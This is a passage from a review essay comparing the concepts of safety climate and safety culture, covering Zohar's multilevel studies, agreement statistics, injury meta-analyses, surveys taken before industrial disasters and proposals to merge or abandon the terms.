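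Another of Zohar's methods comes closer to what the 2012 model requires. An interviewer phones employees and asks them to recall their latest conversation with their manager and rate it against a checklist. One item on the checklist is "He seemed to care more about production costs than safety issues". Each manager then gets feedback based on the last ten conversations. Ratings like these, collected for months and at several levels of management, could show in which situations managers put other goals ahead of safety. But Zohar presents the method as a way to improve what managers communicate, and the slides don't compare its results with an independent study of the culture.

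Hofmann, Burke and Zohar acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had yet validated an integrative model of climate and culture, so theirs remains a plausible proposal. To validate it, one team of researchers would have to infer a company's values from patterns in answers to climate surveys while another studied the same company through interviews and observation, with neither seeing the other's results. The model would have real support if the two accounts matched and correctly predicted what managers did in the next hard case.

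### Thirty-six companies and 401 work groups

A more easily tested consequence of Zohar's theory was that workers may hold two sets of perceptions, one about the company and one about the work group, because they see their own supervisor every day and top management only from a distance. Zohar and Luria expected the group's climate to influence daily behaviour more, because a supervisor's praise or criticism is frequent and immediate, whereas a promotion or pay rise is remote and uncertain. Research on decision-making had shown that people give too much weight to frequent and immediate outcomes, even when this leaves them worse off in the long run.

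Their 2005 study covered 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized factories. Workers filled in the questionnaires anonymously on the premises, and 88% took part. Over the next three months, trained observers visited each group seven times at random moments and recorded the percentage of observed behaviour that was safe. A senior inspector audited each factory's safeguards against hazards such as fire, noise and toxic substances. The 2005 study had a stronger design than the 1980 study, which had relied on inspectors' rankings, but it still did not include injury records.

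Each climate was most closely related to what managers at that level control. The company's climate correlated at 0.46 with the technical audit and 0.20 with the behaviour of work groups, while the group's climate correlated at 0.38 with behaviour and 0.20 with the audit. The two climates correlated with each other at 0.41, so they overlapped but were far from identical.

Zohar and Luria then examined how top management's priorities reach workers. After allowing for how hazardous each factory was, they found that company climate predicted safe behaviour, but the model explained only about 5% of the differences between groups. When they added group climate, the model explained 19%, and they could no longer distinguish company climate's contribution from zero. They concluded that company climate affects behaviour entirely through group climate. Top managers set limits for supervisors, who show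 workers what the priorities are.

The figures fit this chain of influence but don't prove it. Workers rated both climates at the same sitting, so the study cannot show which came first, and workers who trust their supervisor may simply rate the directors favorably too. A contribution too small to detect may also not be zero. The conclusion also doesn't cover every kind of danger. The correlation with the technical audit suggests that top managers influence some hazards directly, by paying or not paying for fire protection, whatever the supervisors do.

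Work groups in the same factory still differed from one another. Zohar and Luria attribute this to supervisors' discretion, which supervisors have because no set of procedures covers every situation and some procedures conflict. Zohar and Luria therefore expected groups to differ less where workers across the company agreed about top management's priorities, and where procedures were detailed and rigid. They measured rigidity with statements such as "There is only one way to do my work". Company and group climates were more closely related in groups with routine, formal work. Groups also differed less where agreement was higher (a correlation of –0.19) and where procedures were more rigid (–0.24), and least where both conditions held.

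The two correlations deserve less confidence than the rest of the study. The difference between groups is measured once per company, and there were only 36 companies. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Zohar and Luria report –0.19 and –0.24 as significant at the stricter 1% level, which would require a much larger sample.

Smaller differences between group and company climate are not always an improvement. Of the groups whose climate was far from their company's, 84.2% had a better one. Zohar and Luria infer that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than company policy more readily than those who are laxer. If they are right, a company that removes supervisors' discretion could lose its most careful groups along with its most careless. But the 84.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's averages, which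 were lower for group climate (3.37) than for company climate (3.69), so it may depend on how Zohar and Luria calculated the distance.

A later thesis, *Lagged Relationships between a Multilevel Model of Safety Climate and Employee Safety* (Heritage, 2012), compared several possible chains of influence using survey data from one Australian oil and gas organization, and the results favoured Zohar's. Heritage also asked about co-workers, whom Zohar and Luria had left out. When Heritage averaged the answers by group, the co-worker score was the weakest predictor of the near misses that employees reported, but with individual answers it was the strongest. Colleagues may matter more than Zohar allowed, or people who have had a near miss may judge their colleagues more harshly.

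### When a perception counts as shared

Zohar's definition applies only to perceptions that members of a group share, so researchers must show that members agree. Suppose two teams of five at an AI developer rate the statement "My manager holds back a release after a failed safety test, even when we are late" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Team A answers 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4, and Team B answers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

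The usual measure of within-group agreement is called r_wg. For a single five-point question it is

r_wg = 1 – (sample variance / 2)

The sample variance measures how far the answers spread around their average. It is the sum of each answer's squared distance from the average, divided by one less than the number of people. The 2 is the variance that would result if people ticked the five boxes at random, with each box equally likely. A value of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the answers are as scattered as random ticks. By convention, researchers often want at least 0.70 before they average a group's answers.

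Team A's average is 4.2. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.8, the variance is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, and r_wg is 0.90. Team B's average is 1.6, its variance is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3, and r_wg is 0.85. The members of each team agree closely. If the company pools all ten answers, the average is 2.9, the variance is 18.9 / 9 = 2.1, and r_wg falls to about –0.05, which means slightly less agreement than random answers would produce.

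The average of 2.9 is misleading, because nobody in either team ticked 3 or has a lukewarm view of their managers. Five people work for managers who delay releases, and the other five work for managers who don't. By Zohar's definition, there are two climates here, one good and one bad, and no climate shared by all ten people.

A second statistic, the intraclass correlation or ICC(1), estimates how much of the variation in individual answers goes with membership of a team:

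ICC(1) = (MSB – MSW) / (MSB + (k – 1) × MSW)

MSW, the mean square within teams, measures how much people differ from their own teammates. The squared distances from the team averages add up to 0.8 in one team and 1.2 in the other. Dividing their total by 8 (ten people minus two teams) gives an MSW of 0.25. MSB, the mean square between teams, measures how far apart the team averages are. Each is 1.3 from the overall average of 2.9, so MSB is (2 × 5 × 1.3²) / 1 = 16.9, where the divisor is two teams minus one. With k, the number of people in each team, equal to 5, ICC(1) is (16.9 − 0.25) / (16.9 + (5 − 1) × 0.25) = 16.65 / 17.9, or about 0.93, so team membership accounts for about 93% of the variation.

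Researchers need both statistics because they measure different things. If every team at the company answered much as Team A did, r_wg would be high throughout and ICC(1) would be close to zero. The company would then have one climate, and comparing its teams would make no sense.

Real answers depend much less on which group a worker belongs to. In Zohar and Luria's study, ICC(1) was 0.17 for work groups and 0.22 for companies, so membership of a work group accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in what workers said about their supervisors. The median r_wg looks more impressive, at 0.80 for groups and 0.84 for companies, but these figures are for scales of 16 statements and are not directly comparable with the 0.90 and 0.85 above. For a scale with J statements, the standard r_wg is J × r / (J × r + 1 – r), where r is the agreement on an average statement, and it rises with J. By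 this formula, 0.80 on 16 statements corresponds to only 0.20 on one.

Zohar and Luria themselves point out that r_wg may overstate agreement, because people tend to use only part of a scale, which makes random ticking across all five boxes an unrealistic baseline. If people chose only among 3, 4 and 5, the variance of random ticks would be 0.67 instead of 2, and r_wg for Team A would drop from 0.90 to 0.70 with the same answers. For this and other reasons, Zohar and Luria measured climate strength by the standard deviation, which needs no such baseline. They still considered agreement high enough to treat the averages as climates, and by the field's conventions it was, although "shared" in this research can mean much less agreement than it does in ordinary speech.

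### Guldenmund and Zohar compared

Guldenmund and Zohar disagree most clearly about which questions a climate questionnaire should include. They agree more about how to interpret the results, since neither thinks that a score alone identifies basic assumptions. Their views of what climate is can also be combined. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) treat climate as one layer of the broader culture, much as Guldenmund does, and describe its content as Zohar does, as information about which behaviours the workplace rewards and expects.

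| Question in dispute | Guldenmund | Zohar | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is climate? | Attitudes towards safety, in the layer of espoused values | Shared perceptions of how safety ranks against other goals; a construct in its own right | Staff can report it in a questionnaire, and basic assumptions lie deeper |
| Can one infer culture from it? | Only the more accessible part; the assumptions require other methods | Not from a score; patterns across situations and over time can reveal enacted values | A single score does not identify basic assumptions |
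| Which is more useful? | Climate as a performance indicator, culture to explain accidents | Climate, to predict behaviour and to guide improvement | Climate is the more practical of the two to track |

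## How surveys fared against accidents and the passage of time

Tracking safety climate is worthwhile only if the scores are related to what later goes wrong. Researchers have looked for that relationship mainly in injury records.

### Climate scores and injury records

In 2006 Sharon Clarke combined the results of the existing studies in a meta-analysis. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.33 in studies that counted injuries that occurred after the climate survey, and −0.22 in studies that counted earlier injuries. The negative correlations mean that better climates went with fewer injuries.

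In their 2010 meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues objected that studies comparing climate surveys with earlier injuries don't test whether a good climate prevents injuries. If anything, they test whether injuries change the climate. A worker who sees a colleague lose a finger to an unguarded saw may well rate the managers lower in the next questionnaire, as Zohar's theory would predict.

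Beus and colleagues therefore analysed the two directions separately. They also separated a group's shared climate from individuals' views, which Clarke had combined.

| Relationship | Results pooled | Correlation | Likely range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's climate and its later injuries | 11 | −0.24 | −0.65 to 0.18 |
| A group's earlier injuries and its climate | 10 | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.08 |
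| Earlier injuries and an individual's view | 32 | −0.16 | −0.39 to 0.07 |

All three ranges include zero, so climate may be closely related to injuries in some workplaces and unrelated to them in others. The evidence on forecasting is also thin, with a combined sample of only 448 in the first row, compared with about 16,000 in the last. The gap between −0.24 and −0.29 is too small to show which influence is stronger, and the order was reversed in Clarke's figures. Climate and injuries probably affect each other.

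Dangerous work could also produce a correlation between climate scores and injuries even if neither affects the other. Half of the questionnaires that strayed from Zohar's definition of climate asked how risky the job was. People in risky jobs report more risk and get hurt more often, which inflates the correlation. This can't explain much of the result for later injuries, because only about 4% of the questions in those studies fell outside Zohar's definition.

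Questions about management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries best. Their correlation was −0.30, and theirs was the only range that excluded zero (−0.41 to −0.18). The correlations for questions about procedures and about communication were slightly positive, the opposite of what was expected, although only four studies had tested each. These results support Zohar and Luria's decision to treat management's commitment as the core of climate and drop the rest. Zohar would also expect perceptions to predict injuries better than attitudes do, but the results don't show this, because the pooled results on workers' own attitudes covered only earlier injuries. Among individuals, attitudes were less closely related to those injuries than climate as a whole was (−0.09 against −0.16), but among groups there was no difference.

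The injury records are also flawed. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries unreported, for instance because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. Workers probably hide more injuries where the climate is bad, which makes those workplaces look safer than they are and weakens the measured correlation. Even so, Beus et al. wrote in 2019 that the meta-analyses consistently linked better climates to safer behaviour.

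### What a correlation near 0.2 means for one organization

A correlation of −0.2 means that climate accounts for about 4% of the differences in injury rates, because the share is the square of the correlation. Suppose an insurer splits the 200 factories it covers into two equal groups by climate score. If both climate and injury rates follow a bell curve, about 56 of the 100 factories with worse climates will have above-average injury rates, compared with about 44 of the 100 with better climates. It makes sense for the insurer to inspect the group with worse climates first. But a journalist who knows only that one factory has a poor climate score, and concludes that its injury rate is above average, will be right only slightly more often than chance.

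Climate may have a large influence on risk even when its correlation with injuries is low, because chance plays a large part in who gets hurt. A team whose habits lead to an average of one injury a year will, by luck alone, have none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. Even a perfect measure of the team's habits could not predict which years those would be.

These figures weaken the case for certifying a single company based on its survey score. They do little to weaken either side's position, because Guldenmund wanted to use climate only as one of several performance indicators, and Zohar's claim was about what generally guides behaviour.

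### Surveys taken before a disaster

In 2003 the staff of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, filled in a safety culture questionnaire. According to the industrial history site Industriminne, one of the platform's wells had a history of trouble, including a hole in its casing, and that December it was found to be damaged and was shut down. On 28 November 2004 the operator, Statoil, lost control of the well while working on it, and gas engulfed the platform. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) credits the crew's imagination with preventing a catastrophe and blames the blowout on a culture in which safety-critical work had come to be optimized for business performance.

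Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the 2003 survey with two investigations of the blowout. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) describes a stark contrast between them. In the survey, staff said they believed that people on the platform followed procedures and reported incidents. The investigations found that people did so much less than those answers had suggested. Antonsen concluded that the basic assumptions at the core of a culture are "impossible to grasp through survey results".

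That conclusion agrees with Guldenmund, who held that deciphering assumptions requires other methods. But in Schein's model, following procedures is not a basic assumption but behaviour, which belongs to the outermost layer. The survey was therefore misleading about something an observer could have seen. Staff may have given answers they knew to be wrong, in which case the survey measured climate badly. Strauch reports that Antonsen gave another explanation, that the staff had become complacent and developed a blind spot. If everyone on a platform regards a skipped check as normal, they can sincerely agree that they follow the procedures, and the questionnaire then correctly measures a shared perception that is wrong.

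Comparing methods before an accident would help tell these explanations apart. Consultants did this for the Norwegian rail administration, whose licence depended on improving its safety culture. Their questionnaires and interviews gave different results, and *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (2017) concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough.

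Snorre A also has limits as evidence. Investigators who know that a well blew out will look for failings, and nobody investigated platforms with similar scores and no blowout as thoroughly. A single accident also can't show whether a survey is useful. Suppose 80 of 100 platforms score well and 20 score badly, and the yearly chance of a blowout is 1% on the first group and 3% on the second. In ten years we would expect eight blowouts on platforms with good scores and six on platforms with bad ones. Most blowouts would follow a good score, even though the risk is three times as high on platforms with bad scores.

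The same problem affects Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*. They surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September 2013, and 31 of its 76 members replied. The questionnaire was more concrete than most. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose which of five descriptions of behaviour best fitted their squadron, presented in random order to make the "right" answer less obvious. Half said they routinely shared their mistakes, and 87% said everyone had the authority to judge what was safe and act on it. In October, a helicopter from the squadron hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The investigators found that the co-pilot had seen the post and not mentioned it, the pilot had changed course without telling the crew, and the crew had departed from the standard radio calls.

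Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that if the survey predicts anything, it predicts the opposite of what it found. One accident is far too little evidence for that, and it involved one crew, whereas the survey described a squadron. They also scored each question by its most common answer, which hid the other answers. On rule-breaking, 32% chose the description in which managers don't always keep their word when there is an operational advantage. On another question, 39% said that nothing changed after incidents. They may have been right, since another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier.

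### Deepwater Horizon and Texas City

In March 2010 the drilling company Transocean had consultants from Lloyd's Register assess the safety culture on some of its rigs after "a series of serious accidents and near hits" at the company (quoted in Energy Voice). Two inspectors spent five days on the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and spoke to at least 40 workers, individually or in focus groups, according to a New York Times report relayed by the law firm Parker Waichman. The rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people and causing the worst oil spill in US history.

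The inspectors' findings closely resemble the invented 82% example. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes a passage saying that "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns" and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. But *Study* (Chernoff, 2010), a CNN report, says that only 46.3% in the same assessment felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal if they had caused it themselves. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, an extract from the Times report published by the Society of Environmental Journalists, adds that workers often saw unsafe behaviour, and that some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took precedence over planned maintenance.

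Asking only whether staff could raise concerns would have given a reassuring result. Answers to more specific questions revealed fear, and a conflict in which drilling tended to take priority. This supports Zohar's advice to ask what happens when safety competes with something else. But nobody could have predicted from the answers that this rig in particular was about to explode. The reprisals that staff said they feared were over dropped objects, which can kill a person on deck but don't cause blowouts. At least three other Transocean rigs in the Gulf also had safety problems and didn't explode.

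Staff at BP's Texas City refinery saw the danger more clearly before an explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005. A few months earlier, management had hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to survey and interview them. Telos reported in January that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident and saw production and budgets rewarded ahead of everything else. The workers had correctly perceived the refinery's enacted priorities, in Zohar's sense. Managers had about two months to act on the report before the explosion, which was not enough time to repair a refinery.

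Staff at Texas City recognized a major danger and told outsiders about it. We can't infer from this case how often staff do so, because people remember the Telos report for the explosion that followed. Telos also combined its questionnaire with interviews, so we can learn little from the case about what a questionnaire could have done alone.

### Injuries to workers and major accidents

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under former US secretary of state James Baker, which surveyed staff at the company's US refineries in 2006. The panel found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. In 2016, according to OHS Insider, the US Chemical Safety Board similarly found that BP and Transocean had concentrated on personal safety on the Deepwater Horizon without giving equal attention to process safety. Aubrey Daniels'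 *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* quotes a Transocean spokesperson's statement that the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

Personal safety is about falls, cuts and dropped objects, which are fairly common, and workers can prevent many of them by how they behave. Process safety is about keeping dangerous substances and energy contained. It depends heavily on design, maintenance and decisions by engineers and managers, often about equipment that most workers never see. A refinery can be strict about hard hats and handrails while it puts off replacing a corroded pipe. The pipe could burst even if workers truthfully agreed that "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable", a statement adapted from Zohar and Luria's questionnaire.

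A survey could accurately measure this refinery's climate for one danger and still give no warning of another. Schneider's rule that a climate is always a climate for something therefore also applies to particular hazards within safety. Neither Guldenmund's nor Zohar's definition specifies which hazards staff should have in mind, so whoever writes the questionnaire has to decide.

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, asked about process safety directly. In 2007 they surveyed 62 sites of a multinational chemical manufacturer, using 12 statements, some of them from the Baker panel's survey. They compared each site's average answers with its records of spills, fires, explosions and property damage in the year before and the year after. Sites with better answers to "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site" tended to have fewer minor fires and explosions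 in the following year (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was somewhat weaker for the statement that health and safety problems are corrected promptly (−0.34).

Most of the other statements did badly. Of the 288 correlations in the tables, 15 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14. All 15 point in the expected direction, which would be unlikely by chance if the tests were independent, but they overlap, since a fire that damages property counts as both a fire and property damage. Fourteen of the 15 involve the two statements about housekeeping and prompt correction, so those may be real findings, but the survey as a whole had little success.

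One of the failures matters for the question about raising concerns. Staff rated whether operators were empowered to take corrective action, including shutting down, when safety devices failed, and their answers had no clear relation to any type of incident. Site averages varied more on this statement than on housekeeping, so it doesn't fit Payne and colleagues' suggestion that such statements failed because sites hardly differed on them. A simpler explanation is that few people know whether they could really stop production until they have tried, whereas anyone can see spilled oil. Payne and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone can tell at a glance whether a site is tidy, but the average worker may be unable to judge maintenance.

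Better evidence comes from US nuclear plants. Strauch describes a 2014 study in which Morrow and colleagues compared staff surveys with unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings and other measures of how safely the plants ran. Plants with better climates had fewer problems, and the relationships were moderate. But a shutdown is much less serious than a meltdown. Payne and colleagues had to leave out the most severe incidents because there were too few to analyse, and every study of this kind faces the same obstacle. Researchers have therefore mostly tested climate against mishaps that are common enough to count, and any claim that it also predicts disasters is largely extrapolation.

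### How long a score lasts

Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, tested how quickly a climate score goes out of date. They apparently used the same 2007 survey, with 7,467 employees at 42 of the sites, but a different set of questions, eight statements adapted from Zohar and Luria. They had records of more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before the survey and the two years after. For each site they calculated the incident rate over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24. They then calculated how much of the difference in incident rates between sites could be explained by climate, beyond factors such as region and the hazards of the chemical process.

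For more serious incidents, such as broken bones or damage of at least $10,000, climate explained 10.8% of the differences in the first month, 5.3% over the first three months, 1.9% over four months, and usually about 1% over longer periods. For minor incidents, such as small cuts and bruises, it explained between 3% and 6% over almost every period up to two years. It explained practically nothing about near misses. Bergman and colleagues recommend surveying staff at least every three months. Bergman went further in a press release quoted in Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, saying that from four months out a survey has "basically no predictive power". The study's figures support this for serious incidents but not for minor ones.

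The three-month limit is less certain than it sounds. Bergman and colleagues counted anything above 1% as worth interpreting, but with 42 sites and eight control variables, random numbers would explain about 2% on average. The figures from the fourth month onward are therefore indistinguishable from noise, and the apparent decline rests mainly on the first three months. The sites also had very similar climates, since where people worked accounted for only 2% of the variation in their answers. The general pattern has some support from the 2010 meta-analysis, in which climate was less closely related to later injuries when researchers had counted them over a longer period, but that comparison involved only 11 results.

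A site's own incident record predicted later incidents much better than the survey did. The rate of minor incidents in the year before the survey correlated at 0.90 with the rate in the year after, and the correlation for more serious incidents was 0.71. Climate scores correlated at only −0.21 with later minor incidents and at 0.08, slightly in the wrong direction, with later serious ones. Sites usually have no such record for disasters, so a survey would be most valuable for predicting those, but the evidence is also weakest there.

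If the decline is real, it is a problem for anyone who infers culture from a single score. A score that reflected something as durable as the cultures in the Belgian research, which stayed stable for at least five years, should not lose its value in a few months. The climate itself may have changed, which would fit Zohar's view of it as a perception that follows events. Guldenmund could accept this too, provided that the outer layer of a culture can change while the assumptions beneath it do not. Alternatively, managers at the worst sites may have seen their results and acted on them. Bergman and colleagues surveyed staff only once, so they could not tell whether the climate had changed.

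Some safety problems do seem to last. In May 2010 Statoil had a serious well incident at Gullfaks C, another of its platforms. The Norwegian regulator ordered a follow-up, in which the research institute IRIS (2011) had to explain why measures taken after earlier incidents, including the Snorre A blowout, had not had the desired effect there. A shared assumption may have survived more than five years and a round of reforms, or the reforms may never have reached Gullfaks C.

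Peter Madsen found that airlines' spending on safety changes with how far they are from their profit goals. Staff who notice the spending could therefore report a different climate from one year to the next, while managers keep following the same rule about when safety is affordable. A single survey would not reveal that rule. Repeated surveys, read alongside the company's accounts, might reveal it if staff do notice changes in spending and answer accordingly.

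## Attempts to combine the two concepts or drop one

Reading a survey alongside a company's accounts means checking what staff perceive against what managers do. In *Towards a model of safety culture*, Cooper (2000) proposed building such checks into the concept of safety culture itself. Cooper, a psychologist and safety consultant, complained that researchers were using climate scores as a "surrogate" for safety culture, although many definitions of culture also covered behaviour and the organization's systems.

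### Climate as one part of three

In Cooper's model, a safety culture has psychological, behavioural and situational parts, each measured differently. A climate questionnaire records attitudes and perceptions. Trained observers use a checklist to work out what percentage of the behaviour they see is safe. Auditors examine the management system, including policies, procedures and lines of communication. The model draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that people's thoughts, behaviour and surroundings all influence one another, though not equally strongly or at the same time. If a warehouse fits speed limiters to its forklift trucks, for example, the drivers slow down at once, but it may take months before they think of slow driving as normal. Cooper objected that layered models allow influence in only one direction, from assumptions outwards.

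On this view climate is one component of culture, and a site can do well on it and badly on another. Suppose a site passes its audit and scores 4.5 out of 5 for climate, but observers find that only 60% of behaviour is safe. Anyone who saw only the survey would rate the site highly, but all three results together would lead them to ask why people who think well of the site's safety ignore its rules. In *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct*, a later defence of the model, Cooper (2016) cites a real example from a 2008 study, in which workers with more favourable views of fall-protection rules broke them more often.

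However, Cooper's model has no real place for basic assumptions. When Cooper matched its three parts to the three layers that Guldenmund had taken over from Schein, he paired the assumptions with the situational part and suggested that auditors could examine them by reviewing policies and management styles. Policies are artefacts in Schein's terms. An auditor would have found the individual bonuses at Schein's American companies, but not the conviction that only individuals can be held accountable.

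Another difficulty is defining what a safety culture is supposed to produce. Cooper defines this product as the effort everyone visibly puts into improving safety every day, such as how quickly they correct hazards and how often they report them. A company can measure this effort without waiting for accidents. But behaviour is then both part of the culture and its result, so some correlation between the culture and its product is built into the definition.

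By 2016 Cooper was calling the use of surveys alone as a proxy for culture "fatally flawed". He advised companies to devote at least 80% of their efforts to management systems and managers' behaviour. His best evidence is a 2004 review by Lund and Aaro, which he says covered 596 interventions. Interventions that changed people's circumstances had much stronger effects than those that tried to change their attitudes. That is a good reason to fit a guard to a saw before putting up a safety poster, but it doesn't show that attitudes, behaviour and systems together form one thing called a culture.

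Cooper also concluded that climate surveys are weakly related to safety outcomes, if at all, whereas behaviour is strongly related to them. But he counted safe behaviour among the outcomes, which favours behavioural measures, and he underrates survey questions about management's commitment, which predicted later injuries in the 2010 meta-analysis. He also had a professional interest in the answer, as a pioneer of programmes for observing workers' behaviour. BSMS, a consultancy he had listed as an affiliation in 2000, published the review.

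### How a safety culture might develop

Bisbey and colleagues combined the existing models in a different way in 2019, keeping the layers and explaining how a safety culture develops. In their view, quoted by Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, culture consists of assumptions, values and norms. Commitment to safety and safety knowledge and skills are conditions that help a culture develop, not parts of it. Staff with this commitment, knowledge and skill are more likely to act safely, and the results of their actions gradually teach them what to take for granted. For example, a nurse who questions a wrong dose will probably speak up again if the doctor corrects it, but may conclude that speaking up is pointless if the doctor ignores the objection.

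Bisbey and colleagues keep climate as the visible side of a group's values, much as Guldenmund does. Their account also includes actions managers can take. But they assembled it from 50 published models without testing it, so its support comes from agreement among theorists.

Results are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a shortcut causes an explosion once in 20,000 uses, a worker who takes it 200 times a year for ten years has about a 90% chance of never causing one. A worker who never does will have learned from 2,000 successes that the shortcut is safe. The process that Bisbey and colleagues describe could therefore produce a dangerous culture as easily as a safe one.

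### Keeping only "climate"

The psychologists Mindy Bergman and Stephanie Payne, who worked on the surveys of the chemical manufacturer, use only the word "climate" in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, a 2018 article for process engineers. They explain in a footnote that they do this because what engineers call safety culture corresponds to what organizational scientists call climate.

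This is a choice of vocabulary, so no experiment could confirm it, but a company that follows it is less likely to claim that a survey has revealed its deepest beliefs. Bergman and Payne also advise companies that ask about several things in one survey, such as climate and tolerance of risk, to score each one separately.

The translation is not exact, though. Elsewhere in the article, Bergman and Payne write that safety staff who say "safety culture" typically mean both culture and climate. They also quote a distinction by Cheri Ostroff and colleagues, in which climate concerns what happens in an organization and culture helps to explain why. Suppose nobody at a plant reported a leak, and an engineer blames the plant's safety culture. A psychologist could restate this in terms of climate by saying that staff had learned that managers didn't welcome such reports. But this would leave out why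 managers didn't welcome them, which the engineer may also have meant to explain.

### Giving up "safety culture"

Others want to abandon the term "safety culture". The sociologist Andrew Hopkins proposed this in 2018 because he found the term so confusing. A year later the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, recommended using "safety climate" instead.

Sherratt and colleagues, who study the construction industry, made a fuller case in an article published online in September 2024. They complain that researchers use the term "safety culture" for very different things. Bautista-Bernal and colleagues judged companies' safety cultures from six entries in a database, such as whether a company had a safety policy, a safety team and a recognized certificate. Tappura and colleagues used what was in effect a climate survey. Oswald and colleagues spent three years as participant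 observers in construction. Sherratt and colleagues value all three studies but doubt that anyone can combine such results into general knowledge about safety culture.

They also accuse researchers of the fallacy of composition, wrongly inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do. Good scores for training, policies and commitment do not add up to a good culture, just as a pile of bricks is not a house. This is a fair objection to anyone who only totals the scores. But parts can still be evidence about a whole, as when bricks laid in straight rows with gaps for windows suggest a house. Cooper's model is more vulnerable to the objection because it holds that the parts of a culture influence one another, and three scores from the same week cannot show which part influenced which.

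Sherratt and colleagues use astronomy as an example of what a mature science does. Astronomers used to define planets by listing them, then replaced the list with three rules that excluded Pluto. Since astronomers still talk about planets, the example supports redefining safety culture more than abandoning the term. Sherratt and colleagues reply that decades of failure suggest nobody will find a workable definition.

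Their alternative is to study each component separately, but they admit that "commitment", one of the most common components, has no accepted definition either. Safety climate also lacks an agreed definition. Cooper cites a count of 51 definitions of safety culture and 30 of safety climate.

Sherratt and colleagues have a better argument, which is based on results. Climate scores have a known relationship with safety performance, whereas Hofmann, Burke and Zohar found virtually no research that connected broader organizational culture with safety outcomes. But a lack of research doesn't show that there is no connection, and Sherratt and colleagues themselves say the research is scarce because studies of what people take for granted are slow and expensive, and a company has to let the researchers in.

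The term could also be harder to give up in industry and regulation than in journals. Sherratt and colleagues asked 516 people, mostly construction professionals, what safety culture is, and 6% replied that they deliberately avoid the term. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not hold for the industry. A Californian regulator requires utility companies to have their safety culture assessed. If researchers stopped using the term, such regulators would still have to decide what to assess, but with less help from research.

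Cooper had already called such proposals "foolish" in 2016. He argued that "organizational culture", the usual replacement, has the same problems of definition, and that without its own term safety would get no more priority than concerns such as product quality. The first point is sound, but the second is a prediction about what managers would do, and Cooper gives no evidence for it.

### Two literatures side by side

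Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research*, analysed 1,135 journal papers published up to the end of 2018 with "safety culture" or "safety climate" in the title. Only six had both terms. This suggests that the two literatures have stayed separate, whereas we would expect them to have merged if researchers had come to treat the terms as synonyms.

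The people involved were largely different too. Li and colleagues listed the ten or so institutions that had published most on each subject, and only the University of Manchester was on both lists. Climate papers cited the *Journal of Applied Psychology* more than any other journal, while culture papers relied more on health care journals. Culture papers spanned 75 subject categories, compared with 35 for climate papers.

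The topics overlapped much more. Patient safety, hospitals, nurses and surveys were common keywords in both literatures, and the journal *Safety Science* published the most papers on each subject, 58 on climate and 59 on culture. But only about 9% of the climate papers listed "safety culture" as a keyword, and about 5% of the culture papers listed "safety climate".

In 2018 the two literatures were still separate, with different researchers studying similar workplaces. The division may be due as much to profession as to theory, since medical researchers mostly wrote about "patient safety culture" and psychologists were more likely to write about climate. A search of titles can't show whether the two groups measured different things, because it sorts papers by the disputed labels.

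### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Kaczur (2017) ran a better test in a master's thesis, *Culture and Climate of Safety in Organizations*, by removing the labels from 46 definitions of safety culture and 26 of safety climate. Four people with no background in the subject then marked what each definition mentioned. Perceptions appeared in 76% of the climate definitions and only 14% of the culture definitions, while behaviour appeared in 29% and 61% respectively.

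So the two terms are defined differently, at least with regard to perceptions. Definitions much less often include the supposed difference in how long culture and climate last. Only 27% of the climate definitions described climate as temporary, and 13% of the culture definitions described culture as stable. This evidence is modest because it covers only definitions, and two researchers who define the terms differently may still use much the same questionnaire.

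Another way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed words and see what people still disagree about. Without "culture" and "climate", Bergman and Payne could agree with the engineers that a survey had recorded what staff perceive, and they would have little left to argue about. Cooper would also be close to Sherratt and colleagues, who suggest that researchers should not rely on a survey to find out whether supervisors are committed to safety. Instead, researchers should check how many workers each supervisor oversees, how long supervisors work and how well trained they are, and compare the results with what workers report. Cooper likewise wants separate measures of conditions, behaviour and perceptions, and disagrees with Sherratt and colleagues mainly about whether to call the three together a culture.

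Guldenmund and Zohar would have more left to discuss if they dropped the word "climate". They could still ask whether attitudes or perceptions of safety's priority predict accidents better, which researchers can investigate. They could also ask whether what staff do depends on convictions they take for granted as well as on what they expect managers to reward, and no choice of words will settle that.

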